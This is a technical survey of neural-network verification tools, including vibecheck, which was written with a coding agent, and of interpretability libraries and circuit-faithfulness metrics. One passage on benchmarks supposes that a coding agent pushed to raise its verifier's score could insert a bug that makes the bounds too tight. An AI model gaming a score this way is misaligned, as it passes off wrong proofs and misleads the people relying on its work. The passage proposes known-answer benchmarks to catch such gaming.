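Nobody seems to have counted how many outside projects use neural-network verifiers, so the evidence consists of examples, several of them from control engineering. *Toward AI Trustworthiness* (2026) looks for sets of states that an AI-controlled system cannot leave once inside. It treats α,β-CROWN as a ready-made function that takes a network, a range for each input, a proposed set of outputs and a time limit, and returns "true", "false" or "unknown". *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) is a tutorial that introduces the same tool to control researchers.

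There is little evidence of industrial use beyond the two French projects that CAISAR's developers report. Ladner and colleagues cite a 2023 report on formal methods by the aviation regulator EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, and two competition benchmarks are named after the company. These benchmarks are evidence that the company has problems of this kind, but not that it relies on a verifier to solve them.

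Most documented use of Auto-Verify is within the ADA Research Group, the team at Leiden and Aachen that maintains it. The group's VERONA package calls Auto-Verify to run robustness experiments. According to the group's *Neural Network Robustness Analysis Framework* page, VERONA is meant to make the group's own results easier to reproduce and extend. VERONA also accepts other verifiers, and the group's *How to guides* explain how to write the Python class needed to add one.

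Even within the ADA Research Group, not every project uses Auto-Verify. CTRAIN, the group's library for training networks that are easier to verify, contains its own copy of α,β-CROWN. The group's *abCROWN* page gives the exact commit and says that users must install a matching version of auto_LiRPA. Fixing the version keeps results stable, but CTRAIN's developers have to update the copy themselves. The group's GitHub page showed 13 stars for Auto-Verify and 51 for VERONA, though stars are bookmarks and so indicate interest more than use.

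## Why vibecheck and n2v were written anew

Auto-Verify and CTRAIN depend on other groups' verifiers. In 2026, two teams that already had their own verifier each wrote a new one. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University, who both work on nnenum, wrote vibecheck. The Vanderbilt University team behind NNV, which runs in MATLAB, wrote n2v in Python. The n2v team wanted to reach more users, while vibecheck seems to have been written partly to try a new way of programming.

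### Two months with a coding agent

The name vibecheck plays on "vibe coding", a term from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (2026) describes it as a practice in which a developer explains in ordinary language what a program should do, a language model writes it, and the developer accepts the code with little or no review, judging it mainly by what happens when it runs.

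Wehbe and Bak made vibecheck over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. The tool's one-paragraph entry in the competition report by Ladner and colleagues refers readers to Bak's July 2026 post, "Verifying neural networks with vibe coding", for the development process. The competition results show how well the tool performs, but not how much of its code the two researchers read or how often they had to correct the agent.

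Most of vibecheck's methods come from earlier verifiers. It uses bound propagation, zonotopes and star sets (two more precise ways of describing sets of values), and mixed-integer programming, which passes the ReLU cases to a general solver. It also optimises slopes in the style of α-CROWN, one of the methods in α,β-CROWN. If the input z of a ReLU can be negative or positive, every line α·z with α between 0 and 1 is a lower bound on ReLU(z). The best slope is 0 for negative z and 1 for positive z. α-CROWN adjusts all the slopes in a network step by step to tighten the final bound. Vibecheck's developers call only one part "maybe new", a branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors.

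The project therefore reused published ideas rather than code. The α,β-CROWN team lists nine members and five other contributors, and names seven earlier works behind its tool. vibecheck's two developers could start from those publications. They were also experts; Bak developed nnenum and helps organise the competition. vibecheck is therefore good evidence of what specialists can do with a coding agent, but weaker evidence of what newcomers could do.

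### The 2026 ranking

These are the results for the most relevant verifiers. Queries solved and start-up times are for the regular track, which had 3,373 queries.

| Verifier | Regular track | Extended track | Queries solved | Start-up time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 600.0 | 3,164 | 5.6 s |
| vibecheck | 2278.6 | 574.0 | 3,108 | 1.7 s |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 478.0 | 2,679 | 7.5 s |
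| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | – | 2,637 | 3.2 s |
| NNV | 1149.5 | 271.3 | 1,991 | 8.2 s |
| n2v | 984.5 | 178.0 | 1,677 | 4.1 s |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | – | 1,551 | 3.6 s |
| ACT | 650.3 | – | 1,558 | 10.9 s |
| nnenum | 489.3 | – | 1,378 | 0.9 s |

Each benchmark was worth at most 100 points, so the maximum was 2,400 in the regular track and 600 in the extended track. In the regular track, vibecheck finished 65.4 points behind α,β-CROWN and 465 points ahead of PyRAT. vibecheck had no penalised answers.

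In the extended track, vibecheck lost 26 points, 24 of them on the benchmark of isomorphic ACAS Xu networks, which used a kind of query new to the competition. It may have done worst there because it had fewer established methods to draw on, but one benchmark is not enough to show this.

Wehbe and Bak also worked on nnenum in the same year. With a colleague, they improved its memory use on convolutions and added some support for residual connections, but it still finished eleventh. The comparison is limited because nnenum ran without a graphics processor and entered about half as many benchmarks. The gap shows that a new design helped, but it doesn't show that an agent writes better code than people do.

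### What the shared benchmarks may have contributed

A coding agent makes the most progress when it can check automatically whether its last change helped. VNN-COMP supplies much of what this requires. The networks and queries are public and in standard formats, each tool's answers from earlier competitions are also public, and ONNX Runtime can check any counterexample. In 2026, the organisers also ran an automatic submission system that returned a file of results to each team. An agent can run the verifier on a benchmark, pick a query where the verifier times out or contradicts an earlier answer, change the code and try again.

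Programmers have used coding agents in this way on another problem. The developer Willison, in *92 posts tagged “vibe-coding”*, describes four parsers for HTML5, the language of web pages, in Python, JavaScript, OCaml and Swift. Their makers used coding agents and one shared test suite. The new parsers were slower than html5ever, an established parser written in Rust. It took 303 milliseconds on one comparison, against 1,035 for the JavaScript version, 1,313 for Swift and 4,189 for Python. (Part of that difference comes from the languages.)

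The HTML5 suite gives the correct output for every test, but most verification benchmarks do not. An agent told to raise its score on those benchmarks could do so by introducing a bug that makes the bounds too tight. Benchmarks with known answers, such as SAT ReLU and SoundnessBench, are therefore especially useful for testing AI-written verifiers.

ReluSplitter, another benchmark in the 2026 competition, allows a different kind of check. Its authors, Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University, take a query and change the network so that it computes the same function but is harder to verify. For example, suppose a value z always lies between 1 and 3. ReLU(z) is then simply z, and a verifier has nothing to split. But one can also write z as

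ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z) + 2

The result is the same, but the inputs to both ReLUs can now be positive or negative. A verifier may settle the original query and time out on the harder version. If it answers sat to one and unsat to the other, at least one answer is wrong, except in borderline cases where rounding matters. Li and Nguyen designed the benchmark to measure performance, but a developer could also use the pairs to look for bugs without knowing the correct answers.

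### Why NNV's developers wrote a Python version

NNV computes the set of all outputs that a network can produce. It describes this set mainly with star sets, which have the form

x = c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ

where c is a fixed point, each v is a direction, and the numbers α₁ to αₘ must satisfy a list of linear inequalities.

For the small example network, the allowed inputs are

(x1, x2) = (0.5, 0.5) + α₁(0.5, 0) + α₂(0, 0.5)

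with α₁ and α₂ between −1 and 1. NNV would then proceed as follows:

1. The first matrix multiplication computes x1 − x2 and x2 − x1. Applying it to the centre and both directions gives α₁(0.5, −0.5) + α₂(−0.5, 0.5). The limits on α₁ and α₂ stay the same.
2. At the ReLUs, the exact method splits the set by sign. If α₁ is at least α₂, the first ReLU outputs 0.5(α₁ − α₂) and the second outputs 0.
3. The output y is therefore 0.5(α₁ − α₂), which is at most 1. The other case gives the same limit.

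The star set in step 1 still records that one value is the negative of the other, which separate ranges do not. But exact splitting can produce a very large number of sets, so NNV also has faster, approximate methods.

The Vanderbilt team extended star sets to videos, graphs and uncertain weights. According to *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026), these extensions were separate prototypes with their own interfaces and evaluation code. The team has now rewritten them around the formula above. For a video classifier, c is a whole video and each v is one way the video may change. To support another kind of data, developers must define its c and v and add rules for its layers, but they can reuse the rest of the code.

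This made NNV easier to extend but did not simplify installation. The *NNV* page on the website of VeriVITAL, the Vanderbilt group, lists MATLAB toolboxes and the verifier CORA among its requirements. MATLAB needs a paid licence, and most people who train networks work in Python. n2v is fully open-source and works directly with PyTorch, which its developers hope will make it easier for both machine-learning and verification researchers to use.

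So far, the new version is weaker at proofs. n2v returned unsat 632 times, compared with 1,028 for NNV, though it found more counterexamples (1,045 compared with 963). Its entry in the competition report also mentions none of NNV's extensions to videos, graphs, uncertain weights or fairness. But n2v starts in half the time NNV takes, and this was its first competition. It is too early to tell whether it will attract more users.

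Both tools also have a probabilistic mode, which changes the meaning of "unsat". This mode runs the network on sample inputs and estimates a set that should contain almost all outputs. In one experiment with an object detector, Tumlin and colleagues used 9,230 samples per property to establish, with at least 99.9% confidence, that at least 99.9% of inputs drawn the same way would give an output inside the estimated set. The remaining inputs might still violate the property. NNV had this mode available in the competition, so some of its accepted unsat answers may not be proofs.

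MathWorks, the company behind MATLAB, wrapped an existing tool instead of writing a new verifier. *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* demonstrates the company's interface, available since release R2026a, for running α,β-CROWN on ONNX and VNN-LIB files from MATLAB. MATLAB users can therefore use the VNN-COMP winner, but MathWorks now has to keep the interface working as α,β-CROWN changes.

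### Reusing a library or an internal format

Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University built SuperSimple on auto_LiRPA, the library that computes bounds for α,β-CROWN. auto_LiRPA already handles convolutional networks, transformers and many other designs, so Kaulen mainly had to add a search for counterexamples and decide which bounds to try first. SuperSimple solved 46% of the queries in the regular track on a machine without a GPU.

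SuperSimple shows roughly what a non-expert can verify with modest equipment, and it reveals benchmarks that have become so easy that they no longer distinguish between good verifiers. Kaulen did not intend it to win, but if it solves a query faster than an advanced tool does, that tool may be doing unnecessary work.

Verifiers that use the same library can inherit the same mistakes. If auto_LiRPA computed a wrong bound for some operator, α,β-CROWN and SuperSimple could both report the same false property as proved. Agreement between α,β-CROWN and vibecheck is probably better evidence that a result is correct, because vibecheck has its own code. But the agent may have learned from existing verifiers and repeated some of their mistakes.

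ACT, from the University of New South Wales, reuses code within a single framework. Its front end converts models and properties into an intermediate representation, an internal format that all later steps read. The back end computes bounds on this representation and generates constraints separately from solving them. Connecting three input formats directly to four solvers would take twelve converters, while a shared representation would take seven. DNNV had relied on a similar saving to support thirteen verifiers. In ACT, however, the saving benefits people who work on ACT, because other verifiers do not read its representation.

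### Checking a ReLU rule with ConstraintFlow

In bound propagation, each operator has a rule that turns bounds on its input into bounds on its output. Developers usually prove these rules correct on paper and then write them again in thousands of lines of Python or C++. *ConstraintFlow* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2024) proposes a small language in which developers write only the rules, and a program checks them.

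In ConstraintFlow, the whole of DeepPoly, an established bound-propagation method, takes 13 lines. The first line says that every neuron has four bounds: two numbers, l and u, and two linear formulas, L and U, in terms of earlier neurons. The neuron's value must never be below l or L, or above u or U. If z is the input to a ReLU and lies between l and u, the rule for the output's bounds has three cases:

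| Input | New l | New u | New L | New U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l is above 0 | l | u | z | z |
| u is below 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| otherwise | 0 | u | 0 | u(z − l)/(u − l) |

The first two cases follow from the definition of ReLU. The last formula in the table is the straight line that joins the ReLU's values at l and u. For the example network, l is −1 and u is 1, so the line is (z + 1)/2, the same one used in the introduction's proof without splitting.

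To check the rule, ConstraintFlow uses the SMT solver Z3 to search for values of l, u and z that put the ReLU's output outside the new bounds. If a developer got a sign wrong and wrote u(z + l)/(u − l), then with l = −1 and u = 1 the upper bound would be (z − 1)/2. At z = 1 this bound is 0 but the output is 1, so Z3 would report the mistake. The check covers one neuron at a time, so a ReLU rule that passes it is correct in any network.

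The rule is short, but its printed code and its explanation differ on how to handle an input that is always exactly 0. The code puts this input in the third case, where the formula divides by zero, but the explanation puts it in the first case, which avoids the problem.

Singh and colleagues wrote rules for several established methods in the same way, including CROWN and DeepZ. Rules that trace bounds back through many layers are harder to check because the number of layers is unknown. For these, the developer must supply a condition that stays true at every step, and Z3 checks that it does. The proof applies only to the rules in exact arithmetic, so a fast implementation on a graphics processor could still contain a coding mistake or round a bound in the wrong direction.

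### What changes when rewriting is cheap

vibecheck weakens one argument for reusing code, which is that a competitive verifier takes a large team many years. For someone whose main problem is an incompatible language or an unsupported operator, asking an agent for new code may now take less time than adapting an old tool. But even vibecheck did not replace everything. It still calls Gurobi, and it relies on formats and published methods that took other people years to develop.

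Agents can also make reuse easier. If neural-network verifiers had a catalogue like the one Beyer and colleagues describe for ordinary software, an agent could run α,β-CROWN instead of imitating it.

When tools are easy to rewrite, shared queries and tests matter more. Without ONNX and VNN-LIB, nobody could have compared vibecheck with twelve other tools on the same problems. More new verifiers will also mean more code that few people have read. *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* argues that such code is unsuitable as it stands for aircraft, cars and other fields where regulators require traceable evidence that software behaves correctly. People most want to verify networks in these fields.

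One remedy is to prove parts of the verifier itself correct, as *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (2026) does for one component of the verifier VeRAPAk. Such a proof may need repeating whenever an AI agent rewrites the component.

Checkable proofs of individual answers suit such code better, because they can be checked no matter who wrote the verifier or how often it changes. If vibecheck produced proofs in Marabou's format, people could run the certified checker by Desmartin, Isac and colleagues on its unsat answers instead of reading its code. The checker would need careful human review, but developers could reuse it for every verifier that adopted the format.

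One competition provides very little evidence about how a tool is maintained. Tumlin and colleagues report that every proposed change to NNV triggers automatic tests, some of them on established benchmarks, and that the team keeps a guide for outside developers and an archived version of its experiments. vibecheck was developed in two months, and its competition result comes from a single commit. Its developers may maintain it in the usual way, or they may find it easier to have a later model write a replacement. A replacement could solve more queries but answer some of the old ones differently, so anyone who cites the 2026 results should keep a copy of that commit.

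## How nnterp gives differently built language models one interface

To repeat an interpretability experiment on a different language model, a researcher first has to find the matching activation in the new model.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers (768 in the smallest version of GPT-2). The lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention module brings in information from earlier tokens, a small network called an MLP processes each token separately, and the layer adds both results to the token's list. After the last layer, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts these scores into probabilities for the next token.

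### Where GPT-2 and Llama differ

GPT-2 and Llama both follow this plan, but in Hugging Face's transformers library the attention module of the sixth layer has a different address in each (counting starts at 0):

- GPT-2: `model.transformer.h[5].attn`
- Llama: `model.model.layers[5].self_attn`

Differences in what a module returns can do more harm than a wrong address, which at least stops the script with an error. Some modules return an array of numbers, while others return a tuple, a bundle whose first item is that array. In version 4.54 of the library, the layers of Llama and Qwen switched from tuples to plain arrays, and Dumas reports that the change caused silent bugs in many experiments.

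Suppose a script runs one ten-token prompt through a model with 768 numbers per token and sets `output[0][:, -1]` to 0. If the layer returns a tuple, `output[0]` is the whole array, and the script sets all 768 numbers for the last token to 0. If the layer returns an array, `output[0]` is the first prompt, and the same line also runs without an error but sets only the last of the 768 numbers to 0 for each of the ten tokens.

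Renaming cannot remove every difference between models. An attention module computes a query, a key and a value for each token. It compares queries with keys to determine which tokens to draw on, and the values carry the information it passes along. Llama computes them in three separate parts, `q_proj`, `k_proj` and `v_proj`. GPT-2 has no separate key module to rename, because a single part, `c_attn`, produces all three as one list of 2,304 numbers. The GPT-2 code in vLLM, a program for running language models quickly, then splits that list into thirds. To ablate only the keys, a researcher can set the output of `k_proj` to 0 in Llama, but has to set the middle third of the `c_attn` output to 0 in GPT-2.

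Even a single model's arrangement of layers can change. For example, the release notes in *pypi transformers 5.0.0* describe a new way to merge separate query, key and value layers into one.

### Re-implementing the model or wrapping it

TransformerLens, a library by Neel Nanda and Joseph Bloom, originally solved the naming problem by loading each model's weights into its own implementation of the transformer. The output of the sixth layer was therefore always `blocks.5.hook_resid_post`, and code written for one supported model worked on the others. But each new architecture had to fit into this shared implementation, and Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, calls any divergence from the Hugging Face version "a latent source of bugs". Support for new models fell behind, and requests for them accumulated.

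Some of the differences were deliberate. By default, TransformerLens changed the weights on loading to make them easier to analyse, in ways that do not affect the predicted probabilities in exact arithmetic:

- It centred the lists of numbers that pass between layers. A list of 5, 3 and 1 became 2, 0 and −2. GPT-2 subtracts the average from a list before any module reads it, so the modules receive the same input either way.
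- It centred the logits. With only two tokens, logits of 3 and 1 became 1 and −1. Both pairs give probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12.
- It merged the learned scale of each normalisation step into the weights that follow, much as DNNV did with batch normalisation.

The TransformerLens version of the model makes the same predictions as the original but has different activations. The first number in the list above, for example, is 2 in TransformerLens and 5 in the original model. Anyone who saves activations with one library and analyses them with code written for the other could therefore get wrong results without noticing.

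Rounding adds smaller differences, and some models amplify them. Mixtral's layers contain several MLPs, called experts, and send each token to the experts with the highest scores. If two experts have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one the model uses. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* gives the standard deviation of the error in Mixtral's logits as about 0.002 in 16-bit precision. An error of that size in one logit changes the ratio between two tokens' probabilities by about 0.2%, too little to matter for most experiments, but the standard deviation does not show how large the worst errors are. Using higher precision or leaving the weights unprocessed reduces the problem.

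The other approach is to wrap the original model. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) presents NNsight, which works with any PyTorch network and lets the user read or replace the input and output of every module. Because the original code still runs, there is no second implementation that could produce different results. NNsight also keeps the original module names, so corresponding modules in GPT-2 and Llama still have different names.

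Speed gave little reason to prefer either design. In tests by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, TransformerLens took 20.6 seconds to load an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and NNsight took 6.0 seconds, probably because TransformerLens had to convert the weights. After loading, both took about 0.33 seconds for activation patching, which replaces activations with those from another input.

NNsight also lets researchers repeat experiments on models too large for their own machines. In the 2024 design, it stores an experiment as a graph of operations, separate from the code that runs the model. A researcher can send this graph to NDIF, a shared service with large models already loaded. This works only for models that NDIF hosts, and the companies behind closed models such as GPT-4 and Claude do not offer this kind of access.

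### Interventions as data in pyvene

In NNsight, an intervention is Python code, whereas *pyvene* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) describes it as data. A short configuration gives the layer, the component and the type of intervention, for example layer 0, `mlp_output` and "replace". Users can save the configuration with the model and share both through Hugging Face. In the models that pyvene supports, they can also refer to components by names such as `mlp_output` and `block_output` without using each model's original module addresses.

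The configuration does not always contain the whole experiment. In the paper's first example, the code that runs the model supplies the prompt, the token position and the choice of three numbers to set to 0, so someone with only the saved configuration could not repeat the result. The paper's description of the position is also wrong. The prompt is "The capital of Spain is", and the paper calls position 3 the third token. Counting starts at 0, so the code changes the fourth token, "Spain", rather than "of".

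Wu and colleagues used about 20 lines of pyvene code to reproduce the main figure of a 2022 study by Meng and others on where GPT-2 XL stores facts, which is good evidence that pyvene can express other people's experiments. pyvene can also run on top of NNsight, so the two designs are compatible.

### What nnterp adds to NNsight

Dumas published the nnterp paper in November 2025 to combine TransformerLens's consistent names with NNsight's use of the original models. When a user loads a model, nnterp does the following:

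1. It loads the Hugging Face version through NNsight.
2. It applies renaming rules for that architecture. In GPT-2, `transformer.h` becomes `layers`, `attn` becomes `self_attn` and the final normalisation step, `transformer.ln_f`, becomes `ln_final`. Llama needs fewer changes because nnterp's names are close to Llama's own. The original names continue to work.
3. It adds shortcuts such as `layers_output[5]`, which always gives the array, whether the layer returns an array or a tuple.
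4. It tests the result. The tests check that outputs have the expected shapes, that changing an activation changes the model's output, and that skipping layers works correctly.

These tests caught the change in transformers 4.54 on the first day, according to Dumas. They also run when someone loads an architecture that nnterp does not officially support. If automatic renaming fails, nnterp's *Adding Support for Your Model* explains how the user can supply the right names. The user can then run the tests again.

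Passing the tests does not prove that every name points to the right part. Attention modules and MLPs return arrays of the same shape, so a shape test would not detect a swap between them. Dumas describes the tests as sanity checks rather than formal guarantees of correctness.

The paper claims support for more than 50 model variants, but gives the number of architecture families as 16 in one place and 21 in another. The appendix lists 26 model classes that passed the tests, including versions of GPT-2, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen. Four of the 26 classes do not yet give access to attention probabilities, the weights that show how much each token draws on the others.

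Attention probabilities are harder to standardise because they are temporary values inside a module, not its output. Reading them requires a slower version of attention. nnterp finds them by the name of a variable in Hugging Face's code, so a release that renames the variable can break this feature. nnterp's *Model Validation & Testing* warns that a model may change the probabilities after nnterp reads them.

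nnterp includes three common methods that use the shared names. The logit lens converts a middle layer's output into next-token probabilities, as if the model stopped there. Patchscope copies an activation from one prompt into another. Steering adds a chosen list of numbers to a layer's output to push the model towards some behaviour.

### One experiment on two models

The experiment below reads the output of GPT-2's sixth layer, sets it to 0, and compares the next-token probabilities before and after:

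```
from nnterp import StandardizedTransformer

model = StandardizedTransformer("gpt2")
prompt = "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of"

with model.trace(prompt):
    before = model.next_token_probs.save()

with model.trace(prompt):
    hidden = model.layers_output[5].save()
    model.layers_output[5] = hidden * 0
    after = model.next_token_probs.save()

change = after - before
```

Code inside a `trace` block runs together with the model, and `.save()` keeps a value for later use. To repeat the experiment on Llama 2, the user only has to replace `"gpt2"` with `"meta-llama/Llama-2-7b-hf"`.

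With NNsight alone, two more lines depend on the model:

| | GPT-2 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Read | `hidden = model.transformer.h[5].output.save()` | `hidden = model.model.layers[5].output.save()` |
| Alter | `model.transformer.h[5].output = hidden * 0` | `model.model.layers[5].output = hidden * 0` |

Two lines are easy to edit by hand, but nnterp saves more work in a study with dozens of interventions and several models. The two lines would also need changing if a layer returned a tuple.

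This experiment is a useful test of the setup because its result is partly predictable. Later layers receive information about the prompt only through the sixth layer's output, so when that output is 0, the model must give the same probabilities for every prompt. GPT-2 still gives some tokens higher probabilities than others, because its later layers add constants called biases. Llama 2 has no biases, so its later layers also output zeros, and each of its 32,000 tokens gets the same probability.

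The same line of code therefore leaves GPT-2 with a default prediction and Llama 2 with no preference. Layer 5 is also at a different relative depth in each model, halfway through GPT-2's 12 layers but less than a fifth of the way through Llama 2's 32. A shared interface lets researchers run the same experiment on both models, but they still have to decide whether the results are comparable.

Looking up the probability of "Paris" is also difficult because each model has its own vocabulary and may split the word differently. nnterp's prompt tool finds the first token of each word of interest, with and without a preceding space. If the model splits a word into several tokens, the result can include the probability of other words that start with the same token.

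### The libraries in 2026

TransformerLens has since adopted the wrapping approach. Version 3.0, released on 17 April 2026, introduced TransformerBridge, which keeps the Hugging Face model and uses an adapter for each architecture to provide the standard names. Larson reports that it supported 48 architectures and 9,000 models at launch, compared with roughly two dozen model families for version 2.0. A test suite compares each adapter's outputs with those of the original model.

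The old loader still works in version 3, but TransformerLens's developers plan to remove it in the next major version. According to the TransformerLens migration guide, the new loader leaves the weights unprocessed, so an older script moved to it can record different activations for the same model and prompt. Calling `enable_compatibility_mode()` restores the old processing. A paper that names only "TransformerLens" and the model therefore no longer gives enough information to reproduce its activations.

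TransformerBridge also handles the difference that nnterp leaves to the user. It has a special component for GPT-2's combined query, key and value layer, and names each of the three separately. Dumas's *A unified interface for mechanistic interpretability of transformers* still lists access to them in nnterp as a wanted feature for version 1.3.0, along with helpers for gradients.

Standard names need exact definitions, as the history of VNN-LIB showed. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists `blocks.{i}.attn.hook_out` twice, once as the attention module's output and once as the token's list of numbers after the layer has added that output. If a number in the list is 4 and attention adds 1, the first description gives 1 and the second gives 5. The code can return only one, so users should check which one it returns before relying on the name.

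Larson is also building a tool that uses Claude to draft new adapters. This is a good task for a coding agent, because the original model supplies the correct output for any test prompt.

A third set of standard names appeared on 31 August 2026. *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) describes the engine behind Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models. The engine runs on vLLM and offers 34 standard places to read or change activations. Lin reports more than 40 times the throughput of Hugging Face's library on the large model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The team compared over 50 models with Hugging Face's versions and with other interpretability engines, and found several wrong outputs in the other engines. A tool that wraps the original model therefore still needs a numerical comparison.

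TransformerBridge now looks like the stronger choice for a new study of many architectures, because it covers more of them and gives access to smaller parts of each model. nnterp suits people who already use NNsight, who can use nnterp's short names for common steps and write ordinary NNsight code for the rest. Working with models that nnterp doesn't support still requires NNsight itself or another library. *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025), for example, presents an explanation library built directly on NNsight that supports models such as BERT, which reads text in both directions. Dumas lists support for such models as future work.

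nnterp also depends on two libraries that keep changing. The nnterp paper describes its main class as an extension of NNsight's `LanguageModel`, while the examples for nnsight 0.8.4, released in November 2026, load models with `TransformersModel`. nnterp warns users if nobody has tested it with their installed versions of NNsight and transformers. Anyone who sees that warning should run the full tests with `python -m nnterp run_tests` before trusting the results, and record all three version numbers with the experiment.

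## How CircuitKIT and Murano make interpretability studies easier to rerun and compare

Standard names let two research groups find the same activation in a model, but the groups may still measure different things. Many interpretability studies look for a circuit, a small part of a network that carries out a particular task. To test a proposed circuit, researchers leave it running, ablate the rest of the network and measure how closely the output matches that of the full network. They call this match faithfulness. The score depends on the values that replace the ablated activations, and research code often has one choice built in. Two papers can therefore report different scores for the same circuit even if neither contains a mistake.

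### A network with two parts

Suppose a network's output is a + b. The value a is 5 for every input, while b is +1 for half the inputs and −1 for the other half, so the output is 6 or 4. To find out which part matters more, a researcher can ablate each one and measure how far the output moves:

| Ablated part | Replaced with zero | Replaced with its mean |
|---|---|---|
| a | changes by 5 | changes by 0 |
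| b | changes by 1 | changes by 1 |

Under zero ablation, *a* looks five times as important as *b*. Under mean ablation, *a* appears to have no effect, because replacing it with its mean leaves its value unchanged. Both measurements are correct, but zero ablation shows what makes up the output, while mean ablation shows what makes the output differ between inputs.

The choice of ablation method also determines whether a circuit passes its test. If the claimed circuit is b alone, mean ablation of a leaves the outputs unchanged at 6 and 4, but zero ablation gives 1 and −1, an error of 5 each time.

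In a test where every answer is a name, one part of a language model might make names in general more likely while another picks the right name.

### How far one circuit's score can move

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) studied a tiny transformer that computes what share of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. The circuit needs this connection under zero ablation but not under resampling, which takes the replacement from another input. Earlier researchers had counted the connection as part of the correct circuit, and three automatic discovery methods had failed to recover that circuit fully. After Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to work on connections and removed this connection from the reference circuit, all three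 methods scored perfectly.

Miller and colleagues also retested the best-known circuit in GPT-2, which Wang and others described in 2023. The circuit performs indirect object identification (IOI). For example, after "Ann and Tom got home, and Tom gave the keys to", the model should continue with "Ann". The usual metric is the logit difference, the score for the right name minus the score for the other one. Wang's team reported that the circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. When Miller and colleagues switched between mean ablation and resampling, ablating components and ablating connections, and all token positions and selected ones, the result ranged from below 0% to above 100%. They also compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same.

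The order of averaging also changes a circuit's score. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit gives 2 on both. Averaging the logit differences first gives 2/2.5, or 80%. Computing a percentage for each prompt first gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) favours averaging first, because a prompt with a very small original difference can produce a huge percentage error even when the circuit has no serious defect. The choice of test prompts adds noise too. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) redrew the test prompts from the same set and found that two scores for one circuit typically differed by up to about 5.6 percentage points.

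*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) cites Miller's study for the claim that changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of discovery methods. Miller and colleagues do not report such a reversal, although their results make one plausible.

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits from the same discovery method. They judged the better circuit to be the one that reproduced the full model's answers more often on new prompts (or, for one task, gave more correct answers). On four language-model tasks, the faithfulness score ranked the worse circuit higher in 18.0% of pairs under resampling, 27.6% under mean ablation and 41.2% under zero ablation. Geng and colleagues also used resampling to decide which circuit was better, which put the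 other two ablations at a disadvantage. That does not explain the 18.0% under resampling, though the circuits in those pairs usually differed by only a point or two.

### CircuitKIT's shared record

Seth and colleagues released CircuitKIT through the company Lexsi Labs in July 2026. The library can find a circuit, evaluate it and use it to change the model, which usually requires separate code for each step. All 13 of its discovery methods write a file called CircuitScores, which holds the model's name, the task, the discovery method and its settings, and a score for each component. Every later step reads this file, so a researcher can swap the discovery method without rewriting the evaluation.

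Six of the methods have been tested on several model families. The recommended ones are forms of edge attribution patching (EAP), which needs a clean prompt and a corrupt prompt with a different answer. EAP scores each connection by multiplying the difference between its activations on the two prompts by the gradient, which is how quickly the output changes with that activation. In the two-part network, let b be +1 on the clean prompt and −1 on the corrupt one, while a is the same on both. Both gradients are 1, so b scores 2 × 1 = 2 and a scores 0 × 1 = 0. EAP thus has a form of resampling built in, and it will never find a part like a. EAP-IG, the default, averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts.

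A short text file can describe a whole run:

```
model: gpt2
task: ioi
discovery:
  algorithm: eap
  level: node
evaluate:
  pillars: [patching, ablation]
```

The last line picks two of CircuitKIT's six tests. Both use the formula

faithfulness = (circuit − corrupt) / (clean − corrupt)

where "clean" and "corrupt" are the full model's results on the two prompts. If these are 3 and −1 and the circuit gives 2, its faithfulness is 3/4. Patching gives the rest of the model its activations from the corrupt prompt, while ablation removes the rest, for example by setting it to zero. The other four tests check whether new samples of prompts lead to the same circuit, whether its score survives rewording, whether it beats random circuits of the same size, and whether it works on a related task.

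CircuitKIT has 16 built-in tasks, and users can add their own by writing a template, such as "The capital of {country} is", that is filled in from the columns of a spreadsheet. EAP subtracts activations position by position, so the clean and corrupt prompts must have the same number of tokens. By default, CircuitKIT drops pairs whose token counts differ, so it would probably drop a pair that uses France in one prompt and Burkina Faso in the other. Models split words into tokens differently, so one spreadsheet can produce different test sets for two models, and anyone comparing the models should check which rows remained.

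### What the CircuitKIT experiments found

Seth and colleagues ran the six best-tested methods on IOI in GPT-2 and compared each method's top 15 components with 15 of the attention heads in the published circuit.

| Method | Patching | Zero ablation | Share of the 15 heads found | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.00 | 0.88 | 60% | 66 s |
| EAP-IG | 1.00 | 0.70 | 60% | 87 s |
| EAP-GP | 1.00 | 0.22 | 67% | 140 s |
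| CD-T | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0% | 25 s |
| IBCircuit | 0.49 | 0.71 | 33% | 63 s |
| ACDC | 0.21 | 0.04 | 13% | 3,322 s |

Unlike Miller's paper, this table shows a reversal, with EAP-GP clearly beating IBCircuit under patching but clearly losing to it under zero ablation. The replacement value may not be the only cause, because CircuitKIT patches connections but ablates whole components. ACDC scores low partly because the experiment forced every method to return a circuit of the same size, while ACDC normally determines the size itself.

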